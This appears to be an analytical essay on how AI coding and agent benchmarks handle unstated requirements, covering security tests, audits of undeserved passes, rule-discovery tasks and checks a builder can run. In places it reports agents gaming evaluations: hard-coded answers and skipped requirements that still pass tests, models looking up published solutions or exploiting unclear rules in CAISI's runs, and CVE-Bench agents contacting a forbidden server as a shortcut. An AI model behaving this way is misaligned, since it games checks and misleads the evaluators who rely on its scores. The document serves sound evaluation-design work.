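In one task, the agent rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. According to the description, the service should parse each entry as YAML into a mapping (a table of names and values). Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which also creates program objects specified in the file, so an attacker could upload a file that made the server create objects of the attacker's choosing. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both suites.

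This is a very strong case for testing an implied requirement, because the safe loader does everything the description asks and no sensible reading of the task calls for the dangerous one.

Other requirements in the benchmark are much harder to infer. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 2.4% for tasks that restrict which addresses a server may contact and 0.7% for tasks that restrict what information it may reveal. Wu and colleagues point out that memory checks are local to the code an agent is writing, while the other two kinds of task depend on a policy that the description never states. They conclude that agents fail to account for how people will use and attack the finished software. But we would also expect low scores if nobody could infer the policy. An agent may correctly infer that a server shouldn't reveal confidential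 data but be unable to infer which fields this company considers confidential.

The researchers also reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". For three of them, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol improved most, from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The same models could write the secure code when asked, so many of the original failures were not due to a lack of skill. Scores on the tasks about addresses and confidential information stayed near the bottom even with the extra sentence.

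Five security experts reviewed the descriptions, and a second expert agreed with the first on more than 93% of a sample of 30 tasks. The reviewers checked that the interfaces were complete and that the text neither revealed the secure solution nor pushed agents towards the vulnerable one. They did not check whether a competent developer would infer the security requirements, so their agreement doesn't show that the requirements are fair. Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 115 come from public records of flaws in released software, so the original developers had missed them too. That doesn't excuse the flaws, but it makes it hard to claim that any competent person would have avoided them.

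A model can get a low security score because it can't write the secure code or because it doesn't guess that the task requires it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) calls the first a capability failure and the second a specification failure. Farinha gave agents written security requirements from his own manual, selected by a program that used only the task text. On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 server applications from the BaxBench benchmark, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21).

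Yet the number of BaxBench programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18, because fewer passed the functional tests. Six programs that had passed without the requirements now failed, four of them because they were stricter than the task. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used "pass1". Another refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.

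The task set no minimum password length, so the test's password, "pass1", looks valid, but many security engineers would reject it. An agent that infers this and rejects the password fails the test as a result. The builder could avoid the conflict by using a longer password in the test. Farinha's results are only suggestive, because each experiment used one model and one attempt per task, and he classified the failures after seeing them.

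### Requirements the agent can find or ask about

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) also grades unstated requirements, but it places evidence for each one where the agent can find it. In its 205 scenarios, an agent carries out a user's request in a simulated set of apps and devices. For example, a user might ask it to delete old documents to free up space. The agent can check whether a file has a backup, and it fails if it deletes files without checking.

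Two experts independently reviewed each scenario. They asked whether an agent could discover the requirement without a trick, and whether users in general, not just the scenario's author, would expect it. The researchers kept a scenario only if the reviewers were unanimous, at least one leading model met every requirement, and at least one scored 70% or less. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models tested, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

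This procedure is more careful than most, but a language model wrote the first drafts and kept making them harder until another model failed, which will tend to favour unusual expectations. A single passing model may also have been lucky. In one example, a user at a medical appointment asks for "Do Not Disturb", and the agent may need to let emergency contacts through. Many people would want that, but some would be annoyed when the phone rang.

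A benchmark can also let the agent ask about unstated requirements. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent receives an incomplete request from a client, played by a language model that knows the full requirements. The benchmark then tests the agent's knowledge of those requirements separately from its software. If the software handles refunds, for example, a question might be which cancellations qualify for one, while the software tests check how the program handles approved and unapproved cancellations. If the agent answers correctly but its program fails, the fault is in the programming. Testing a requirement the agent never asked about is still fair, because it could have asked the client.

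*ICAE-Bench* (2026) separates the same two faults by giving agents different amounts of information about the same tasks, from a vague request to the complete requirements. This is useful because a single score on vague requests mixes two different skills, finding out what a client wants and building it. In the results, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints from its simulated user than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but scored one point lower overall.

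### How TestJack decides which implied requirements count

*TestJack* looks for passes that agents didn't deserve, so it has to decide when an unstated requirement can count against them. It calls the requirements that the prompt states explicit and the others implicit, and it assumes that three sets of behaviour fit inside one another:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

As before, B(T) is the tested behaviour and B(P) is the required behaviour. B(G) is everything the reference solution does, including choices nobody asked for, such as the wording of a log message.

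TestJack looks for mistakes in the gap between B(T) and B(P) as follows:

1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It examines the attempt for code that the tests never run, hard-coded answers and other faults.
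4. It writes a test for each fault it suspects.
5. A second agent compares each test with the prompt and rejects any that demand behaviour the prompt doesn't call for.

A new test counts against an attempt only if it checks a requirement of the prompt, the reference solution passes it, and the attempt fails it. Without the first condition, an agent could fail for wording a log message differently from the reference solution. The second condition protects agents from mistakes in the new tests, which a language model wrote.

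The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five coding benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. This lowered the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. Four-fifths of the refuted attempts were on DeepSWE, so the overall rate mostly reflects that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the audit refuted only 7.6% of passing attempts.

Some of these attempts broke explicit requirements in the prompt. In a task for Navidrome, a music server, the prompt asked for a new database column to store album image paths. The agent never created the column, but the official test checked only that a scan of the music folder found `cover.jpg`.

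TestJack uses the other models' attempts as evidence of whether a reader can infer an implicit requirement. A model *skips* a requirement if most of its passing attempts at the task fail the new test, and the verdict depends on how many models skip it.

| Does the prompt state the requirement? | Share of models that skip it | Verdict on an attempt that fails the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | refuted |
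| No | half or fewer | refuted, because most models inferred the requirement |
| No | more than half | not refuted, because the prompt is ambiguous |

Suppose five models pass the refund task's official tests, and two of them usually pay automatically when L is "none". Because the other three don't, TestJack treats the requirement as inferable and refutes the attempts that pay. If a third model usually paid, TestJack would attribute the failures to the prompt instead.

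The rule gives a sensible result in a task for Textual, a library for text-based interfaces. The prompt requires a flag called `is_following_end` but doesn't define it. The flag could mean only that the reader is at the end of a log, or also that automatic scrolling is on. All 30 audited attempts used the first meaning, while the reference solution used the second. TestJack therefore attributed the mismatch to the prompt, which one extra sentence would have fixed.

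But the researchers admit that agents may skip a requirement even when it is clear. Training often rewards agents only for passing tests, and the programs that run them often include instructions to make as few changes as possible. Different models may also misread a task in the same way.

This weakness matters most for the requirements Gabor cares about. Both models he tried let files escape from the repository, so that requirement would count as ambiguous under TestJack's rule and their failures would be excused. Most of the security failures found by Wu and colleagues would be excused too, because on 314 of the 450 tasks, at most one of their six models wrote working, secure code. A majority of models can't show what a competent person would infer, only what current agents tend to do. The verdict may also change as models improve, even though the prompt stays the same.

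The opposite mistake is also possible. If most models round numbers in a particular way, for example, TestJack may treat that as a requirement and refute a model that made an equally reasonable choice. Only the second agent, which compares the test with the prompt, protects against this.

A cheaper version of the audit takes the tests written for a few attempts and runs them on every other attempt at the same task. It refuted 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, compared with 1,265 in the full audit, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its refutations. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts.

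TestJack also assumes that the official tests never enforce more than the prompt requires. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed that this is false for many tasks. TestJack examines only passing attempts, so it can remove an undeserved pass but can't restore one that an unfair test denied. The 33.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the agents' work was correct. The audit also can't catch flaws that the reference solution shares. If the builder's own version of Git let files escape, TestJack would discard any test for that problem.

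### When experts would give different answers

Even an expert can't infer some unstated requirements. In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Koutian Wu describes a task in which the agent has to calculate how a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water. Plant scientists have several accepted ways to model this. When Wu's coding assistant replaced some of the reference solution's equations and constants with others that a scientist could defend, some of the resulting answers failed badly.

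The assistant concluded that the task was a guessing game. Koutian Wu disagreed at first, because he didn't want to supply the constants. He argued that a scientist has to know which equations fit a problem and where to find the values, and that an agent given all of them only has to do the programming. This is Gabor's argument applied to science.

They eventually distinguished hard tasks from valid ones. A task is hard if an expert who reasons correctly has to work to pass it, and valid if that expert can pass it. The original task was hard but not valid, because an expert could choose a sound model and still fail.

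The repair was to tell agents which family of models the reference solution used, the one named after the scientists Collatz, Ball and Berry. Koutian Wu also wanted the task to say whether its light figures were already in the form the model needs. He still left out the equations and constants, but kept internet access so that agents could look for them. His rule is to give only enough context "to make the target unique".

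This rule is better than stating everything or trusting experts to infer it, because it identifies what has to be public. In the refund task, the agent doesn't need to see `return a <= L`, but it does need to know which limit applies. The rule can still fail if papers within the named family use different constants. The tests should then accept any of the published values. Koutian Wu doesn't report how agents performed after the change, so we don't know how much easier the task became.

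### May the agent look up the answer?

Searching the literature is part of the skill in Koutian Wu's task, but it could be cheating in another benchmark. An agent can't use general competence to work out which case applies, so rules of conduct are poor candidates for implied requirements.

In 2025, CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, searched records of its own test runs for cheating and found that some of its instructions were to blame. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it hadn't told models not to look up published solutions. CVE-Bench is meant to test whether agents can attack a server through a particular vulnerability, but CAISI's instructions hadn't required them to use it, so an agent could crash the server with a generic attack instead.

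Another rule was too broad. The CVE-Bench prompt limited models to the information and files provided. CAISI meant this to stop them from finding ready-made attacks, but taken literally, it also stopped them from downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do and which CAISI considered acceptable. A model that obeyed the rule was at a disadvantage to one that ignored it. The new prompt explicitly allows agents to inspect the source code and forbids them from looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

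NIST now recommends stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". Otherwise the score partly measures how willing each model is to exploit an unclear rule. It also recommends checking for violations, since an unenforced rule gives an advantage to models that break it. Benchmark builders should publish their rules with the tasks. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their records.

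NIST calls some behaviour cheating even if no rule forbade it. It bases this judgement on what the evaluator intended to measure, and deliberately leaves aside what the model should have understood. This is the right way to decide whether a score is evidence of skill, because an agent that copies a published solution hasn't shown that it can solve the puzzle, whatever the instructions said. But if nobody told the agent not to search, giving it a zero enforces an unstated rule. The evaluator should instead discard the run and repeat it with the rule in the prompt.

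The main argument for leaving requirements unstated doesn't apply to a ban on published solutions either. Mentioning files outside the repository alerts the agent to a fault it might have missed, but the ban doesn't help it solve the puzzle, so the builder loses nothing by stating the ban. The exception is a benchmark meant to measure whether models respect the spirit of their instructions, which NIST treats as a separate question.

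### Criteria for testing an implied requirement

Before testing an implied requirement, a builder should be able to trace it to something the agent can read or ask about, such as a project file, the behaviour of a program the task names, or a client's answer. The backup status in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenario meets this condition, but a company's private policy on confidential data doesn't, however sensible it is.

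Independent experts should also agree that the unstated requirement is part of the task. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter required two experts to agree. The experts should see only what the agent sees, at least at first. A missing security check looks obvious to someone who has just read the attack that exploits it, but the developers who wrote the original code had not seen that attack.

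Finally, the test shouldn't penalise any other reasonable reading. *BackendForge* requires this of its hidden tests, and TestJack applied the same condition to the undefined flag in Textual. The builder can often meet this condition by making the test less specific. A test for Gabor's version of Git could accept any error message, or none, as long as the file outside the repository stays unchanged.

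Some important requirements will fail these criteria, and a builder may still want to know whether agents meet those requirements without a reminder. Wu and colleagues handle this well by reporting working code and secure code separately. A reader who thinks a security requirement was impossible to infer can still use the functional score.

In the refund task, the case with L = "none" meets the first criterion, because the published rule allows automatic payment only if a ≤ L, and that condition can't hold without a limit. The test should forbid automatic payment and accept either an error or a request for approval. But some developers would have the program fall back on a default limit, so the builder should ask a few developers whether that is acceptable. If they disagree, the builder should add a sentence to the task or drop the case.

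## When is it fair to hide the rule itself?

If developers disagree about an unstated requirement, the benchmark builder can usually resolve the disagreement by stating it. But stating the rule would defeat the purpose of a *rule-discovery task*, where the agent must work out a rule from evidence such as examples, corrections or the results of its own actions. Unlike a requirement that professionals are supposed to infer, this rule can be new to everyone, because the evidence should be enough to find it.

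Hiding the rule is fair only if the agent knows there is one to find, either from the instruction or because the format makes it obvious. The evidence must also fit only one rule, which is hard to arrange.

### Evidence that fits two rules

Suppose a task gives the sequence 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number. Doubling gives 16. But the gaps are 2 and 4, so the next gap could be 6, which gives 14. A hidden test that accepts only 16 would fail an agent that answered 14, even though both rules fit the sequence.

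Adding 16 to the sequence 2, 4, 8 rules out any rule that gives 14 as the fourth term, but rules other than doubling still fit. For example, if we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible numbers of regions inside the circle for two to six points are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. Showing more terms doesn't remove the problem, because whatever number comes next in a finite list, some polynomial fits the extended list.

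The builder therefore has to limit the kinds of rule the agent should consider. For example, the task could state that each term is p times the previous term plus q, with p and q fixed. If the agent sees 2, 4 and 8, then 4 = 2p + q and 8 = 4p + q, so p = 2 and q = 0, and the next term must be 16. If the agent saw only 2 and 4, more than one answer would fit, since adding 2 gives 6 and doubling gives 8.

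The evidence is sufficient if every permitted rule that fits it gives the same answers on all the hidden tests, even if more than one such rule remains.

### Learning which airlines to exclude

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CLR-Bench, a benchmark for agents that keep notes and rewrite them after each attempt. Each of its 20 task chains has four levels, and every level adds a hidden rule to those from earlier levels.

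In one chain, the agent writes a program that counts the flights on each department's expense claims, excluding flights "in review queue B8". The task gives Lufthansa as one airline in the queue and states that the label stands for a real-world category, without naming it. It also lists the airlines that may appear, with their home countries. The agent therefore knows that there is a rule to find and that it probably covers more than Lufthansa. The hidden category is the founding members of Star Alliance, a group of cooperating airlines.

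During practice, the program must return the largest departmental total. The agent can submit up to three programs, and at level k each one runs on a public example and 2k + 1 hidden inputs. The benchmark returns every input the program gets wrong, with an explanation. Here the agent learns that Thai Airways belongs to queue B8 and that ITA Airways doesn't.

The final test instead requires the sum of the departmental totals and has five hidden inputs. At level k, 5 − k of them contain only the example values, such as Lufthansa. Each of the other k inputs tests one rule by also including two members the agent has never seen, such as United Airlines, and seven non-members.

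A program that excludes only Lufthansa also counts the United flights, so it gets the wrong sum. It passes only the inputs without new members, a share of (5 − k)/5, which is 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 at the four levels. Adding Thai Airways to its list lets it pass practice but doesn't raise its test score. An agent's score can therefore fall from level to level even if it forgets nothing.

### What the probes establish

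An agent could score low because it has never heard of Star Alliance, or high because it guessed the category from Lufthansa alone. To rule out both explanations, Qiu and colleagues ran four probes on each hidden category with the model GPT-6-Luna. Some probes include a "lesson", a fixed text that explains that every label stands for a well-known named grouping, such as an alliance or an official list, and describes how to use the feedback. The lesson does not name any category.

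| Probe | What the model receives | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Known | candidate values, one round of feedback and the lesson | names the category and sorts at least 80% of the values correctly on average |
| Hidden | the label and one example | does not recover the category |
| Learnable | practice feedback without the lesson | identifies between one-sixth and two-thirds of the unseen members |
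| Solvable | practice feedback and the lesson | sorts at least 80% of the remaining values correctly |

The last probe shows that a model can recover the rule when it has the lesson. Without the lesson, the probes require only partial success. They therefore show that the full task is fair for an agent that has the lesson, but they don't show whether feedback alone is enough. In the main experiment, the researchers ran each method once with the lesson and once with feedback alone.

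The results differ greatly between the two models the researchers tested in full. The table gives average scores across the four levels for ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the two best of six note-keeping methods when agents had only feedback. A program that memorises the examples would average 50%.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 47.8% | 32.5% |
| Complete practice record, no rewritten notes | 52.3% | 70.3% |
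| ACE, feedback only | 52.5% | 78.3% |
| ACE, with the lesson | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, feedback only | 52.8% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with the lesson | 68.3% | 84.0% |

Without practice, GPT-6-Sol, the stronger model, did worse than a memorising program because it guessed categories, such as airlines based in Europe, from the example and excluded too much. With feedback, it solved about 60% of the inputs that contained unseen members. GPT-6-Luna solved only 8% of them, although with ACE it passed 95% of the practice levels. Its notes usually listed only the airlines it had seen.

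Such a list could be a cautious response to very little evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, revealing another member from the second attempt onwards, so that a list made after the first attempt failed again. GPT-6-Luna's note-keeping methods added the new member to the list but still missed the one that hadn't been revealed.

The lesson's advice on using the feedback raised GPT-6-Luna's ACE score only from 52.5% to 55.0%, while its statement that labels stand for named groupings raised it to 71.5%. Like the formula with p and q, that statement limits the rules the agent has to consider. The feedback-only score therefore measures both whether the agent can find the right grouping and whether it guesses that the builders had named groupings in mind.

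Qiu and colleagues treat that guess as part of learning. GPT-6-Sol's results partly support this view, since the lesson added only 3.0 points with ACE and 5.5 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But a strong model's ability to guess what the builders meant doesn't show that the evidence ruled out other interpretations. The scores with the lesson are better for measuring rule discovery alone. Even these scores include mistakes in applying the rules, since GPT-6-Luna averaged only 58.0% when told every category by name without feedback.

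The airline example may be ambiguous even with the lesson. One agent given the lesson noted that B8 was Star Alliance, meaning the whole alliance. If ITA Airways was outside the alliance on the date of the builders' list, the feedback fits both the whole alliance and its founding members. The lesson's advice to choose the best-known grouping would then favour the whole alliance, which is wrong. The mistake would matter if the test included airlines that joined later. It probably does, because the builders prefer non-members from rival groupings that contain the example. They report that only one grouping in their library fits the evidence, but the agent never sees the library.

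### Games without instructions

An agent can also gather the evidence itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The published prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It explains how to reply but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes an action and sees what changes. It may be able to press up to five keys, undo an action and select a cell. The first level is easy, so players can learn the basic idea by trying things, and later levels combine what they have learned. The designers avoid numbers, letters and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players don't need to recognise them.

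The designers had ten members of the public try each game without instructions, because each player sees different evidence and there is no fixed set of examples to check for ambiguity. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them independently completed every level the first time they played it. If fewer did, the designers looked for where players got stuck and revised the game.

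The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Two complete solutions are still good evidence that a player can learn enough for the test to be fair. They are unlikely to be luck, because the builders allowed random play at most one success in 10,000 attempts at a level, except on some opening levels. But a player might finish a level without understanding it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a dataset of people thinking aloud while they play these games, could help reveal such cases.

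These human tests matter because a very low score can make a benchmark look unfair. At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on games that people had already solved. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra on games that aren't public. The two runs used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a game:

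| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a provider adapter.

Both harnesses give access to the same games, so missing clues can't explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse in the Standard harness. It more likely lost track of what it had learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and compress the conversation. Under the official harness, no leading model had solved any level of that game after the first. When evidence arrives over hundreds of moves,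 a builder has to consider how much of it the agent can still use.

Hiding the benchmark's scoring rules is harder to defend than hiding its game rules. An agent that needs 100 actions for a level that the human baseline completes in 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. A run also ends once the agent has taken five times as many actions as a typical human. The published prompt mentions neither rule, so an agent could reasonably spend many actions exploring and lose most of its score. The human players earned a bonus for finishing a game, not for using few actions, so the comparison with people may still be fair. But one more sentence in the prompt could tell agents to use as few actions as possible, and it would reveal nothing about the games.

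An agent may also be able to state a rule before it sees any evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game in Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, before making its first move. That game used common mechanics. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, the model scored below its predecessor. The first result is therefore poor evidence that the model can discover rules, even if the game was fair. Testing with random play wouldn't reveal this problem, because it measures luck rather than familiarity. The Hidden probe in CLR-Bench is a better check because the model must state the rule before it receives any feedback.

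### Making the 30-day rule discoverable

In the refund task, by contrast, nothing signals the 30-day rule and no feedback reveals it.

A builder could make the hidden refund rule a fair discovery task by telling the agent that the shop refuses refunds to accounts younger than some whole number of days, from 1 to 365. The agent could then submit trial requests, each time using an account age in the middle of the remaining range, and see whether the shop refuses them. It would find the threshold in at most nine trials, because 2⁹ = 512 is more than 365. With only three trials, it would usually have to guess the exact number.

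The builder could provide fixed examples instead, but would need to choose them carefully. A refusal at 12 days and a payment at 45 leave every threshold from 13 to 45 possible. Hidden tests at 5 and 60 days would be fair, but one at 20 days would not. Examples at 29 and 30 days would identify the threshold exactly. Before using the task, the builder should give the same material to someone who doesn't know the threshold and see whether they find it.

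## How can a builder find unstated rules before release?

A newcomer who tries a task using only the public material may reveal a missing rule, but a builder can find many such rules sooner and with less effort. Suppose the builder of the refund task works for a shop that refuses refunds to accounts under 30 days old. She is so used to the rule that she writes it into the reference solution but forgets to put it in the instruction. Several checks could help her notice this before release. The first ones need only the task and its tests, while the later ones need solutions from other people or agents.

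### One plan for the task and the tests

A builder can start by deriving the public task and the hidden tests from the same document. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, did this for five tasks in which agents program a simulated controller for tanks, heaters and similar equipment. For each task, they first wrote an engineering plan covering the intended behaviour, safety limits, abnormal cases and acceptance criteria, then derived both the agent's written description and the hidden tests from it. Their principle is that if an *assertion* (a single check within a test) matters, the public task should state the requirement behind it, and otherwise the benchmark should not grade it.

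In the easiest task, a pump fills a tank. The description tells the agent to switch the pump on when the level is below 30, switch it off above 80, and keep the previous safe setting in between. The pump must also stop if the input is malformed or the last reading is more than 1,000 milliseconds old. The hidden tests check, for example, that a running pump keeps running between the two levels and that it stops after the timeout. An agent that tries only very low and very high levels will miss both cases, even though the description states both rules.

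García-Carrasco and colleagues don't measure how well their descriptions and tests agree, but their scores offer some evidence that they do. With one submission per attempt and no feedback from the hidden tests, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts, including at least two of three on every task. The public material was therefore enough for a strong model to pass all five tasks. With detailed feedback and the chance to resubmit, GPT-5.4 again passed 14 attempts, while one weaker model rose from 4 to 10. An unstated rule would probably have held back GPT-5.4 too, until the feedback revealed it.

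A shared plan can't help with a rule that its author never writes down. The refund builder adds the 30-day rule while coding, so the plan doesn't contain it. A plan can also be too vague. If it states only that a limit separates automatic refunds from the rest, the instruction can also leave out what happens to a refund exactly at the limit, but a test of a = L needs a specific expected result.

### A sentence for every assertion

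Next, the builder looks for the sentence in the public task that supports each assertion. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to do this on a large scale, for tasks that train coding agents rather than test them. An agent removes a feature from an open-source project and describes what the feature did, and the agent in training has to rebuild it. The expected results come from running the original code, which also does many things that the description doesn't require, so these tests can also contain unstated rules.

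Each test therefore lists the requirement it covers. An agent then reviews every assertion for restrictions that the description doesn't support and replaces them with checks of the required behaviour. The last column below shows this process applied to the refund task.

| Unsupported restriction | Treatment in CodeMidas | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of a message | check only what the description fixes, such as the type of error | accept any wording that asks for approval |
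| An order that the description doesn't require | check the behaviour without enforcing the order | accept a list of processed refunds in any order |
| A private function or variable | test the behaviour some other way, or reject the task | run the program instead of calling `check_limit` |

The young-account case should fail this review because the refund instruction doesn't mention account age. The builder can then add the rule to the instruction or drop the case.

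Loosening a test can make it accept wrong programs. If the builder replaces "the result is approval" with "the program finishes without an error", the program W1, which pays every refund automatically, passes. Ye and colleagues guard against this by running the finished tests in six fresh environments. Both runs with the feature missing must fail, and all four with the original code must pass. But tests that fail a project with the whole feature missing might still accept a half-built one, so the builder should also rerun the mutants after each change to the tests.

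Some evidence suggests that carefully built tasks are better for training. A model trained on 3,000 of the filtered tasks scored higher on three benchmarks than one trained on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned and filtered. The filtering also removed tasks with leaked solutions and tasks of unsuitable difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fairer tests.

### A reviewer who sees only the public task

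The author of a test can usually find a sentence that seems to support it. A builder who already has the 30-day rule in mind might accept "handle refunds responsibly" as a statement of that rule. *BackendForge* therefore splits the work between two agents. One writes candidate tests and quotes the text behind them. The other decides whether to keep each test, using only the written specification and the interface description. Its instructions forbid it to treat the reference solution, common practice or its own engineering preferences as requirements. It may keep a test only if the specification states the requirement or makes it unavoidable, but it must not reject a test merely for being strict.

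Such a reviewer is useful in cases like a request to delete a record that doesn't exist. Some web services return the code 404, meaning that they found nothing, while others return 204, meaning success, because the record is gone either way. Both are sensible, so a test that accepts only one code enforces an unstated rule unless the specification names that code. Most of the 113 candidates that the reviewer filtered out had similar faults.

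The builders give no error rate for the reviewer, and their procedure makes the reviewer's mistakes hard to find later. After building a first suite, they sent a new candidate test to the reviewer only if the reference service failed it. This saves effort, but a sound service is more likely to fail an unfair test than a fair one, so the reviewer sees a higher share of unfair tests than it would in a random sample. Once the reviewer accepts a test, a coding agent changes the reference service until it passes. If the test was unfair, running the reference service again can't expose it, because the service now follows the unstated rule.

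The procedure added 640 tests to the existing 7,250, and the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved fell from 31 to 16 out of 56. If the reviewer had wrongly accepted 5% of the additions, the suite would have gained 32 unfair tests, and under all-or-nothing scoring each could make a task impossible to pass fairly. Much of the drop may still reflect real mistakes, since many of the new tests concern access rights and stored data, which are easy to get wrong. People could settle the question by checking a random sample of the 640.

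### A second solution that works differently

A reviewer may approve a narrow test because they can't think of another solution. Running a second correct solution against the test is more reliable, so Che and colleagues give every task one, which they call a behaviour-preserving control. If the control fails, they relax the test or discard the task. This check would have exposed the fault in the pylint task, where a correct fix fails if it lacks a helper called `get_annotation`.

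Che and colleagues also want the reference solution to pass with room to spare, which matters when a test sets a numerical tolerance. Bercovich (2026), who writes and reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, gives an example in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. One of his tasks is to train a program to represent words as lists of numbers, so that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should come out near "king". Over 25 runs, the rank of "king" among the nearest words varied from 1 to 40. A builder who ran the program once, saw "king" ranked third and required it to be in the top ten would fail some good solutions.

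The second solution has to be different from the first and written independently. In GameLogicBench, one agent builds the judge, the reference solution and the control, so all three can share a hidden assumption. If the refund builder writes two programs herself, both will refuse young accounts. A programmer who has seen only the public task will write one that refunds them, and the conflict will show up on the first run.

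A builder can also check whether the reference solution depends on knowledge that only the task's author had. Bercovich wants the solution to work as an agent would, by inspecting the system, finding the problem and only then fixing it. One that goes straight to the answer may rely on such knowledge. He describes an invoice task in which the reference solution matches misspelt names by counting the letters that differ. The method looks reasonable, but the author also chose the misspellings and could have chosen some that it misses. In the refund program, a builder would find the number 30, which has no source in the public files.

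### Reading the failed attempts

When agents fail a trial run, the builder has to work out whether the task was hard or unfair. Bercovich's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, a shorter guide on the benchmark's website, calls failed runs especially useful because they can show that the instructions, tests or environment need tightening. His longer guide suggests running five attempts and looking for what the failures have in common. The builder can also turn an agent's log into an alternative solution and step through it inside the task's environment.

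Sometimes the agent is plainly at fault. Bercovich saw GPT-5 get stuck in an interactive text editor that it had opened but couldn't operate. But if five agents all pay the refund for the 12-day-old account, and the instruction supports that result, the builder should suspect the test. She still has to compare their answer with the public task, since the agents may share a bad habit.

Ye and colleagues automate this comparison. A coding agent tries each task four times, and a reviewing agent judges from the description, the code and the test results whether each attempt meets the requirements. If a correct attempt failed or an incorrect one passed because of a fault in the tests, they reject the task. They separately drop every task that a strong model always passes or always fails, though they acknowledge that they can't tell the cause from the results alone. This second filter makes sense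 for training, where the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. A benchmark builder shouldn't copy it, because it would remove the hardest fair tasks along with the impossible ones.

Builders also need to read successful attempts. In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on earlier guidance and their own experience, Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting unusual results in pilot runs. Repeated failure on easy tasks may mean that the tasks are impossible, while success only on hard ones may point to a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web servers, agents kept passing one kind of attack because they could contact a forbidden server themselves instead of making a web application do it. Success rates fell by 10% after the builders closed the shortcut.

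Trial runs do miss unfair tests that agents happen to pass. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` leaves no failure to investigate.

### End states, answer formats and remaining flaws

One of the checklist items that deal directly with unstated rules is that a test of the final state should accept every state that a successful agent could reach. Bercovich describes a task in which the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations as different users, while others inspected the permission settings. The tests that inspected the settings might reject an unusual arrangement that has the right effect, so the builder could drop them and keep the tests that tried the operations.

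The task should also state the answer format if the grader depends on it. Zhu and colleagues mention a math grader that required the agent's answer to begin with "Answer:". They also cite work in which unstated assumptions about format made models' measured performance 5.3% too low.

The checklist also asks for an automatic solver that completes the task, and for an environment that stays fixed after release. Both would have helped OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use. After its builders wrote the tests, websites changed. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered one agent's measured score there by 28 percentage points. They in effect added a rule that nobody intended, because the tests now required pages that no longer existed.

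No procedure will find every flaw, so the checklist asks builders to report those that remain and estimate their effect. For eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, the builders did not acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation. A builder with thousands of tests could have outsiders check 100 at random. If they judged three unfair, the true share would probably lie between about 1% and 8.5%, a wide range but more informative than no estimate.

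### How often automated auditors are wrong

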